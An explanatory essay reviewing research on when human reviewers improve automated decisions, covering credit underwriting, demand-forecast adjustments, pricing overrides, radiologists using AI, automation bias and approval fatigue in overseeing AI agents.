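Jansen and colleagues found signs of an agency problem around one of the lender's rules. When a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, underwriters needed an exception and had to charge high-risk borrowers more. Just below that limit, they could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate, which helped them beat rival lenders. Underwriters did favour riskier borrowers there, with lower credit scores and more bankruptcies. After three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate eight points lower than the underwriters' loans, and a profit 7.5 points higher.

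The machine outperformed people by a wider margin on difficult cases, where one might expect a careful reading of the file to help them. Its lead was 4.2 points among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points among the rest.

The American result doesn't contradict the slider experiment, because the two studies tested different changes. Jansen and colleagues replaced people with a machine, while Costello and colleagues gave more freedom to people who already had a machine's recommendation and could accept it in most cases.

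The people in the two studies also knew different things about the borrowers. A supplier may deal with a customer every week, notice that its orders are shrinking and hear gossip from its competitors. The car lender acquired its loans through dealerships, so its underwriters probably knew little about borrowers beyond what was in the file. If so, they were relying on hard information, as the machine was, and formulas had long done better with such information in Meehl's comparisons.

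Control over the interest rate gave people another way to reduce profit. Trade credit of this kind carries no interest, so Credit2B's suppliers could adjust only the amount. The car underwriters and the Chinese loan officers could adjust the rate, and both groups charged less than the machine would have. On a five-year car loan with an average balance of half the original sum, an extra 0.44 points of interest a year comes to about 1.1% of the amount lent. If the lender's loans were like this, lower rates could explain a good part of the 2.7-point gap. A lower rate is sometimes justified, since a borrower may refuse to pay the machine's rate. But an underwriter who wants to win a loan can always cut the rate, even if he knows nothing about the borrower.

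### When soft information is favouritism

An officer who says she knows a borrower may mean that she has checked his order book, or that they grew up in the same place. In the Chinese data, decisions were slightly better when existing clients or acquaintances had referred the borrower, but clearly worse when the officer and borrower had shared origins. Someone who recommends a friend risks their own reputation if the friend doesn't pay. A shared home province gives no such assurance and may make the officer more lenient.

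Incentives seem to affect how officers use these ties. On 1 July 2024, the company began giving the default rate on an officer's past loans as much weight as the number of approvals. In the second half of the year, the effect of shared origins was no longer statistically significant, and three of the five signs of soft information had stronger positive effects. Officers apparently became more careful about whom they favoured when they would suffer from a default. However, unfamiliar industries and borrowers with other loans led to larger losses than before, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about.

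An honest officer can also misread what she learns. She may, for example, judge a confident applicant more reliable than a nervous one with better accounts. Costello and colleagues cite research by Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2019), who found that biases in how lenders interpret soft information reduce the quality of their loans.

Profit on approved loans can't reveal the most troubling kind of favouritism, in which an officer refuses a sound business because of its owner's province or ethnic group. A refused application produces no loan to measure, and Chen and colleagues had no data on refusals. Jansen and colleagues cite several studies in which automated lenders discriminated less than traditional ones, which is a reason to be wary of officers' discretion. However, Costello and colleagues note that models may also be biased against minority groups, so removing the officer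 does not guarantee fair treatment.

A lender can reduce the risk by asking officers to record facts that somebody else could check. If an officer writes "The son will help with the interest", a colleague can telephone the son, who could also sign a guarantee. A colleague cannot check "I have a good feeling about this family", and the officer might not have written it about a family from another province.

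### When a chatbot writes the application

Lenders also get soft information from what borrowers write. On Prosper, an American website where individuals lent to one another, applicants used to describe themselves and explain why they needed the money. Earlier research found that lenders could use word choice, clarity and tone to judge the risk of default more accurately than with credit scores alone. Language models may weaken these signals, because a careless applicant can now send a letter as polished as a careful applicant's.

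Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, simulated this change with 231,144 Prosper applications from 2007 and 2008. They had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions, with instructions an ordinary borrower might give. People who compared the versions thought the new ones were better written and were more willing to lend. The researchers then trained a model on past decisions to imitate how lenders had used the descriptions and the financial data.

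The rewritten descriptions were more alike and less useful for predicting default. If lenders had kept deciding as before, approval rates would have risen by up to 6.5 percentage points for some groups of borrowers. But the false positive rate, the share of bad loans that lenders fund, would have risen by 8.3 points, more than doubling. Lenders' return on investment would have fallen from 23.9% to 14.5%. When the researchers let the simulated lenders adapt by relying more on hard information, the return recovered to 20.6%.

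These figures come from a simulation in which ChatGPT worked from what each applicant had already written. A real borrower using a chatbot could answer its questions with a useful new fact, such as a contract that starts next month, or could let it invent one. Only 8.4% of the original applications received funding, so the researchers also had to correct statistically for the missing repayment data on the rest.

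The simulation is most relevant to lenders that judge applicants by their writing. An officer who interviews an applicant can ask about what the letter left out, although the applicant can rehearse answers with a chatbot too. For the electrical supplier, a well-written email about the distributor's late payments is now weaker evidence of a well-run business. The account manager can still ask to see the disputed invoices and the photographs of the damaged goods.

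## Does market knowledge improve an automated forecast, order or price?

The account manager's news about the distributor's large new contract affects production as well as the credit limit. The distributor will soon order more parts, and the supplier has to decide how many to make before the orders arrive. Many manufacturers and retailers use software to make the first estimate of each product's sales from its past sales. Planners then adjust some of these forecasts for things the sales history can't show, such as next month's promotion, a competitor's shortage or a customer's plan to open more shops.

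Planners often agree these changes in meetings with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a pharmaceutical company that held 17 such meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

### Forecast value added

Firms can measure whether this effort pays by calculating forecast value added, which is the error of the software's forecast minus the error after adjustment. If S is the software's forecast, A the adjusted forecast and Y actual sales, then

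forecast value added = |Y − S| − |Y − A|.

A positive result means the adjustment helped. Suppose the supplier's software predicts sales of 1,000 circuit breakers in each of four months, and a planner changes each forecast.

| Month and reason for the change | Adjusted forecast | Actual sales | Software's error | Error after adjustment | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: distributor's new contract | 1,300 | 1,200 | 200 | 100 | +100 |
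| February: sales "feel strong" | 1,050 | 980 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| March: distributor shuts a warehouse | 700 | 750 | 250 | 50 | +200 |
| April: promotion | 1,400 | 1,150 | 150 | 250 | −100 |
| Average | | | 155 | 117.5 | +37.5 |

The planner reduced the average error by about a quarter, although two of her four changes made the forecast worse. In February she moved the forecast in the wrong direction, which always adds to the error. In April she was right that sales would rise but raised the forecast too much. A change in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the change needed. Sales were 150 above the software's forecast, so any increase below 300 would have helped, but she added 400.

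A firm needs both forecasts to calculate this, so it must keep the software's figure when a planner replaces it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system, recommends keeping every version. It also warns against simple rankings of planners, because a firm may give the hardest products to particular people. For example, a planner who handles promotions can have the largest errors and still add the most value.

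### What planners achieved at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known field study of these adjustments. It covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers, which made pharmaceuticals, food and household cleaning products. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners who lowered a forecast were much more likely to improve it than those who raised it.

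*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the manufacturers' planners adjusted between 61% and 92% of forecasts. When they lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 46.9% of actual sales to 26.6%. When they raised one, it grew from 29.1% to 39.6%. The median error after an upward change fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so the typical increase helped a little, but a minority of very large misses pushed up the average.

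Fildes and Goodwin put the manufacturers' overall gain at 3.6 percentage points. They say adjustments would have improved accuracy by more than 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward changes. That larger figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners would still have adjusted. Averaged over all the forecasts they did adjust, the gain would have been about nine points, more than double what they achieved.

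Part of the advantage of downward changes comes from measuring errors as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast of 1,000 when sales are 500 is wrong by 100%, while a forecast of 500 when sales are 1,000 is wrong by only 50%. Correcting a forecast that is too high therefore reduces the percentage error more than correcting one that is too low by the same number of units. But planners also chose the right direction more often when they lowered a forecast, and this result doesn't depend on percentages. The table shows how often planners correctly predicted whether sales would be above or below the software's forecast.

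| Type of change | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Upward, smaller half | 55% | 36% |
| Upward, larger half | 74% | 61% |
| Downward, smaller half | 63% | 77% |
| Downward, larger half | 79% | 82% |

The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often choosing a stock level that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops didn't run out, rather than predicting the most likely sales. If the software predicted 500 units, a planner might enter 550 for safety and call it a forecast. That precaution is sensible, but it counts as an error when the 550 is measured as a forecast. It can also do harm if somebody else takes the 550 for expected sales and adds a second safety margin.

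Clearer instructions may not be enough to separate the two tasks. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which people raised their forecasts when they knew the firm had a high target for keeping products in stock, even though the researchers told them to predict the most likely sales and rewarded them for accuracy. In the paper's own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, a high target led to more overforecasting during promotions.

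### What the size and direction of a change suggest

Fildes and Goodwin think large changes to a forecast do better than small ones because planners, who would have to explain any unsold stock, make them only when they have reliable information about an event that the software has missed. Small changes are often based on weaker evidence. Some planners seemed to alter a figure slightly just to show that they were doing their job, and others did so because they weren't sure of what they had heard. Planners also attributed random movements in sales to causes such as customers stocking up before a price rise, and then adjusted the next forecast to match.

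The direction of a change also hints at the reason for it, because most people in a planning meeting want sales to be high. A planner can raise a forecast just because colleagues in sales and marketing are enthusiastic about their own promotion. Lowering it would disappoint them, so she probably needs a fact to justify it, such as a customer's decision to close a warehouse. Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that planners had expected real increases and only misjudged when they would happen. At the manufacturers, a third of the changes made in the month after a wrong-direction change were also in the wrong direction.

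The size and direction of a change are only rough guides to whether it improves the forecast. Large changes may look better partly because planners make them where the software is least accurate and there is more room for improvement. A large upward change can be the most harmful if it rests on optimism, since the planners' tendency to forecast too high grew with the size of the change.

### Better forecasts without better information

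A later study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy, apparently meaning the share of products that improved. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention a large error in the previous forecast as one trigger.

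This is compatible with better average accuracy at three of the four companies. An average can improve when only half the products do if the gains are larger than the losses, as they were for the circuit breakers. Planners can also improve a forecast without knowing anything new. If a market has shrunk and the software still predicts 10% too much for every product, a planner who cuts every figure by 10% will improve the forecasts, but correcting the software would have the same effect.

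In the earlier data, much of the gain from the retailer's planners probably came from making up for poor software. When they lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given an error of 24.5%, though the planners may have had only provisional sales figures at the time. The manufacturers' planners are more likely to have known something about the market. Their downward changes brought the error to 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for repeating the previous month's sales.

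Fildes and colleagues also found that statistically correcting the planners' adjusted forecasts improved them. For instance, if a planner's increases are usually twice as large as they should be, software can halve them. The planner still tells the firm that something will happen, but the firm relies less on her estimate of how large the effect will be.

### When more information makes a promotion harder to forecast

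Planners should be able to improve a forecast most when a promotion is coming, because software that uses only past sales cannot anticipate next month's price cut. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal studied how people use the information they are given. They asked management students to forecast sales of 12 supermarket products, each about to go on promotion. The students knew that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. A screen modelled on commercial forecasting software showed them 24 periods of past sales, including one earlier promotion, and a software forecast that did not account for the new promotion.

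The screen also showed up to four reasons why the promotion might do better or worse than average. One mentioned a budget of over £1 million, twice the usual amount, and another a failed attempt to get a celebrity's endorsement. None of the reasons affected the simulated sales. Because nothing showed how much a reason might change sales, the safest forecast was based on the average uplift, which meant 300 units for a product with a baseline of 200.

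The median student added only 30%, which would give 260. Students' forecasts rose and fell with the uplift in the single earlier promotion, although one promotion is a poor guide to the next. They also weighed the reasons against each other, and their forecasts were about 10% lower with four discouraging reasons than with four encouraging ones. Fildes and colleagues think the estimates were too low mainly because students settled on a figure between the software's forecast and the sales in the last promotion. In a second experiment, the extra information again drew participants, this time executives, away from the average.

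The experiment shows that people gave weight to facts such as a celebrity or a larger budget without any evidence of their effect. It can't show that such facts never matter, because the researchers made them useless for prediction. A planner who had compared 30 celebrity promotions with 30 ordinary ones would have a good reason to depart from the average.

Planners at real companies can make the opposite error. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study by Trapero and colleagues (2013) in which a manufacturer's planners often adjusted forecasts too much for promotions. The students didn't have to please a sales team or worry about running out of stock, which may explain some of the difference. Fahimnia and colleagues also describe an experiment by De Baets and Harvey (2020) that suggests a partial remedy. When people received a statistical forecast that already included the promotion's usual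 effect, bias almost disappeared and random error fell by 20%.

### Merchants who overrule a stocking tool

A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily make more money. Misjudging demand costs more for a part that earns £50 than for one that earns 50p. Two field experiments at retailers of vehicle spare parts therefore measured profit.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a tool that flagged products for removal from particular stores. Merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could override the tool and keep a product in a store. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchant in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. They raised profit for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining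 ones.

A growing product has a short sales history that understates future demand. A merchant may know that a car model is now old enough to need its first brake replacements, which the tool couldn't predict from last year's sales. For a part that has sold for ten years, the tool has plenty of data, and a merchant who keeps the part in stock may just be reluctant to drop it.

The second experiment had a more favourable result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. Kesavan and colleagues found that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation, across 17,476 products and 24 merchants.

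They also examined how the merchants improved the forecasts. If e is the algorithm's error and a is the merchant's adjustment, the adjusted forecast has an error of e + a, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is

Var(e) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(e, a).

Adjustments add their own variance, Var(a), so they reduce the total variance only if merchants lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough to make Cov(e, a) less than −½ Var(a). A merchant can therefore know something useful and still make the forecasts worse. Here the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,768. The merchants could tell which products the algorithm had wrong, whether from private information or from a better reading of the sales data. Shifting all the forecasts up or down doesn't explain the gain, because the average adjustment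 was only 0.32 units.

Merchants' adjustments again helped most with growing products, where they cut the average squared error from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products the error hardly changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. Profit margins also mattered. The fifth of products that earned the most accounted for 97% of the net gain, while adjustments reduced profit on some of the low earners. Merchants may pay more attention to products that make money. On products from large suppliers, profit rose although the small improvement in accuracy could have been due to chance, so a firm that measured only forecast value added would have missed the benefit.

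The two experiments suggest that merchants help more by correcting a forecast than by overruling the stocking decision. In the first experiment, they had to judge both how much would sell and whether that justified the shelf space. In the second, they judged only how much would sell, and the algorithm handled the shelf-space question, which is mostly calculation. Merchants were not randomly assigned to the two arrangements, so the products or the tools could also explain the difference. But research on combining forecasts has found a similar pattern. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, reports work by Brau and colleagues in which feeding planners' judgement into a model worked better than letting them adjust its output, both in the laboratory and in most field tests.

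Overrides can also change when a shop orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none.

### Managers who overrule a price

A hotel manager may know that a wedding party is about to book 30 rooms, and could use that knowledge to set a better price than software would. But changing prices takes time, so managers leave many of them alone. According to *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of hotel-room prices, this is a reason for the algorithm to recommend something other than the best price. Suppose a room is priced at €100, the best price is €110, and the manager acts only on differences of more than €15. She would ignore a recommendation of €110, leaving the price €10 too low, but would accept one of €116, which is only €6 too high.

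Full automation would set the price at €110. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* estimates that hotels would earn more by fully automating their prices, even though they would lose what the managers know. This estimate comes from a statistical model of the managers' behaviour. A trial in which some hotels automated their prices would be stronger evidence, particularly about rare events such as the wedding.

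Managers can also ignore differences between markets that software would use. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a pricing experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries at a company whose managers often charged the same price across markets. Knowledge of one market helps little if the manager sets a single price for all of them.

A price override can affect later recommendations too. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), which summarises research by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, explains that overrides change the sales data from which the algorithm learns. Suppose a hotel manager doubles the price for a music festival and fills every room. If the data don't include the festival, the algorithm may treat the full hotel as evidence that guests will pay double on an ordinary weekend.

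### Planners who work with newer systems

Most of the planners in the older studies were correcting simple methods that extrapolated from past sales. Better software leaves planners less to correct, but they may also treat it differently. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing to AI forecasts. Managers reacted more strongly to errors by the AI system than to errors by a traditional one, and made larger adjustments when the AI system performed poorly. Larger adjustments help if the fault will recur, as when the system has missed a lasting fall in demand, but they make the next forecast worse if the error was due to chance.

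People improved on a language model's orders in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). They often departed from its recommendations just after a jump in demand, and for a blazer they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached. The sales figures and the product's name were enough to justify both changes, so they aren't evidence that people had private information. Language models had improved on standard inventory formulas by the same kind of reasoning, so a better model could probably make some of the same improvements as these people.

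Other researchers are trying to automate the adjustment. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a language model revise the first forecast through a limited set of actions, each supported by evidence. This could prevent the small, unexplained changes that planners at the four companies wasted time on. It would also let the system use a promotion calendar or a customer's email that no planner had time to read. But to raise the circuit-breaker forecast in January, the system would need some written evidence of the distributor's contract, which the account manager had only heard about by phone.

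## Why do reviewers often fail to add what they could?

Suppose the supplier's system refuses the distributor more credit, and the account manager reviews the refusal and lets it stand, although the distributor would have paid. She may know nothing that the ledger doesn't show. She may know about the new contract but assume there is a good reason for the refusal. She may consider the contract but give it too little weight. Or she may have 200 requests to clear by the evening, or no authority to change the limit.

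The supplier's files would show only that a person had confirmed the refusal, so they would look the same in each case. But extra time would help only a manager who is short of it, and practice in weighing evidence would not help a manager who has no new information to weigh.

### When people and AI do worse together

Complementarity means that a person and a system together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to find out how often this happens. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so that tests with different scoring can be compared. A negative number means the combination did worse.

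| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Together, against people alone** | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| **Together, against the better of the two alone** | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Tasks that meant choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
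| Tasks that meant creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but on average, using whichever of the two was stronger alone would have worked better. Creative tasks may be an exception. Their average gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person chose between them. A lawyer who drafts a clause with an AI system is therefore doing a creative task, while one who approves or rejects the system's clause is doing a decision task.

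In two tasks from one set of experiments, people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone only when people were better than the AI to begin with. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

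The hotel reviews also show how hard that choice is. If the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated, the two would disagree on about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. To improve on the AI, a person would have to choose correctly in more than 69% of them. An overall score of 69% implies that people chose correctly in about 60% of the disagreements, which is better than tossing a coin but worse than always accepting the AI's answer.

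In both tasks, the person and the AI judged the same text or photograph, so experiments like these can't show what an account manager adds when she has heard something the system hasn't. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The AI systems tested are now at least three years old. Even so, the pooled results are a good reason not to assume that adding a reviewer will help. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference.

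### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested reviewers who did have extra information. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI system's predictions, the patient's history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system had only the X-ray.

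Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each estimate with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to that opinion. This small improvement shows that the radiologists had useful information the AI lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. They did move their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist, working without the AI, had been confident that the condition was absent.

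To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the estimates that radiologists gave with and without the AI:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds before seeing the AI).

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI's prediction added to what she already knew. The values b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 fitted the radiologists' behaviour best, as did the assumption that they treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though it came from the X-ray they had just read.

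Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and raises her estimate to 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based only on the same shadow, so she should stay at 50%. But the AI's figure is well above one in ten, so she takes it as further evidence of disease. It represents a ninefold increase in the odds, from 1:9 to 1:1. If she gave that increase full weight as separate evidence, her estimate would rise to 90%. At a weight of 0.26, it rises to 64%, which is still too high.

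Now suppose she sees nothing unusual and stays at 10%, while the AI reports 90% because of a mark she overlooked. If her reading of the X-ray was uninformative, she should move to 90%, but with the estimated weights she moves only to about 31%. The same habits can therefore make a radiologist react too much to a prediction that repeats what she knows and too little to one that adds new information.

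Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight that radiologists gave the AI "automation neglect". It is the opposite of deferring to a machine, so more scepticism would not have helped the typical radiologist. Someone who correctly combined the radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Because few managed this, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or the AI alone. The Chinese loan officers who did worse with borrowers who had several other loans may have had similar trouble combining evidence.

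The conclusion depends on the radiologists and the AI staying as they were. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and others might learn to. Agarwal and colleagues first released the paper in 2023, using an algorithm from 2019 that could not read a patient's notes. A system that could read them would leave the radiologist with less information that the AI lacks.

### Accepting advice from a failing machine

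Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues (1999), in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and checked other sources less when they had the automation. It also cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI gave them a wrong answer.

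Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, examined what happens when a system that used to work starts to fail. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96% accurate in tests. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that nine were right for the first ten recordings, six for the second ten, five for the third ten, and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

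Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first, and could then change it.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Participants resisted some of the bad advice, since anyone who always followed it would have scored zero in the last block. But in the group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, the initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. From the second block onwards, accuracy was lower with the AI than without it. People who had already found the right answer sometimes gave it up after seeing a wrong recommendation.

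Answering first was supposed to prevent this, but the group that did so scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues think the participants began to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in the initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI did. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

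In the first block, participants made the opposite mistake. They scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Reviewers can therefore overrule a system too often while it works and still trust it too much after it fails.

A real malfunction would rarely make every answer wrong, and doctors normally have a patient to examine. The blocks always came in the same order, so something other than the AI's decline could have affected the results, though tiredness is unlikely because the initial answers stayed steady. The trial is good evidence that people can abandon a correct judgement, but its participants had no private information about the patients. An account manager who has seen a signed contract may be harder to talk out of her judgement than a student who thinks he has heard a faint murmur.

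### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Reviewers in real workplaces do not always defer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

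When two equally good models disagree about an applicant, the difference in scores reflects how the models were built more than it reflects the applicant. The more an officer relies on the score rather than the rest of the file, the more this arbitrary difference affects the decision.

Among applicants with two different scores, about 4.4% got in when the officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. With an admission rate of 4%, a one-point increase would still make an applicant about a quarter more likely to get in.

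The result is evidence against strong deference, but it doesn't show that the officers added anything. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have used the score but discounted small differences, or may have given it little weight from the start. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, but they would have done so even if nobody had looked at it, because the models had learned to predict the university's own decisions. The officers could read recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which the models never received. It is hard to test whether they used those letters well, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

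The university also gave its officers little reason to defer to the score. It presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and never used it to accept or reject anyone automatically. The officers might have followed the score more closely if they had been required to justify every departure from it.

Lee and colleagues describe mixed results from other settings. In a study of a child welfare hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen misstated the risk, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), people who monitored automated recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. The hotline staff also had information from the caller, which may have helped them notice a wrong score.

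### Too little time or authority

A reviewer who has useful information and would weigh it well still needs time to use it. If an account manager spends seven hours a day on 60 credit decisions, she has seven minutes for each, which is enough to phone a customer about a late payment. If the supplier's system sends her 840 decisions, she has 30 seconds for each and can only read the screen. The screen shows only information the system already has, so the supplier has in effect removed her private information by giving her more work.

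AI agents make this problem worse. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code or making a payment, and may ask its user to approve some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users can't keep up with the plans, tool choices and intermediate results an agent produces. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that more agents produce more to review, and that repeated requests can make approval a reflex long before any failure shows that review has stopped working.

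AI assistance doesn't necessarily save the reviewer time, either. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions, because they had one more thing to consider.

Reviewers can lack real authority even when no rule forbids overrides. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a framework for medical AI by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who argue that a clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A doctor may have permission to reject a recommendation but no way to stop the order the software has already sent to the pharmacy. An account manager may be free to raise a credit limit but know that her bonus will shrink if the customer defaults and that nobody will ask about a good customer she turned away.

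The user of an AI agent has a different conflict of interest. She wants the agent to finish her task, and examining each request delays it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that she benefits from approval and is also the person responsible for refusing it.

### When reviewers lose practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and pays less attention. But the operator still has to take over when the machine fails, and machines tend to fail in the unusual cases that demand the most skill.

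Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." An experienced programmer who mostly approves an agent's code grows less familiar with the program and may have trouble finding even a simple fault. A beginner may never learn enough to recognise one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the plan or the tests are wrong.

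The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the argument for it. The argument comes from a position paper that relies partly on developers' accounts of their own boredom and on early research that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that someone has become worse at checking an agent's work. A better test would measure how well people do the task unaided before and after months of using the system, and compare them with people who had not used it.

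Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person may not have followed. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The first reply is stronger, because getting used to agents would not give people time to read everything the agents produce.

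Commercial reviewers can lose information as well as skill. The account manager heard about the distributor's contract on one of her weekly calls, which she made partly because she used to set the credit limit herself. If the system now sets the limit and she only confirms it, she has less reason to call. After a year, she may be as good as ever at judging what customers tell her but hear much less from them.

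### What an approval rate can show

A firm whose reviewers approve 98% of automated outputs can't conclude from that figure alone that they have stopped reviewing. If an AI agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 20 would do harm, a reviewer who blocks only those 20 also approves 98%.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each request and rejects 16 harmful actions and 4 harmless ones | 98% | 16 |
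| Rejects 20 requests at random | 98% | 0.4 on average |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, but the careful one stops 40 times as many harmful actions. Her 16 correct rejections save £16,000 if each harmful action would have cost £1,000. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved. If a better agent proposed only five harmful actions in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of its requests. A firm that set a target for rejections would then be asking her to reject good work.

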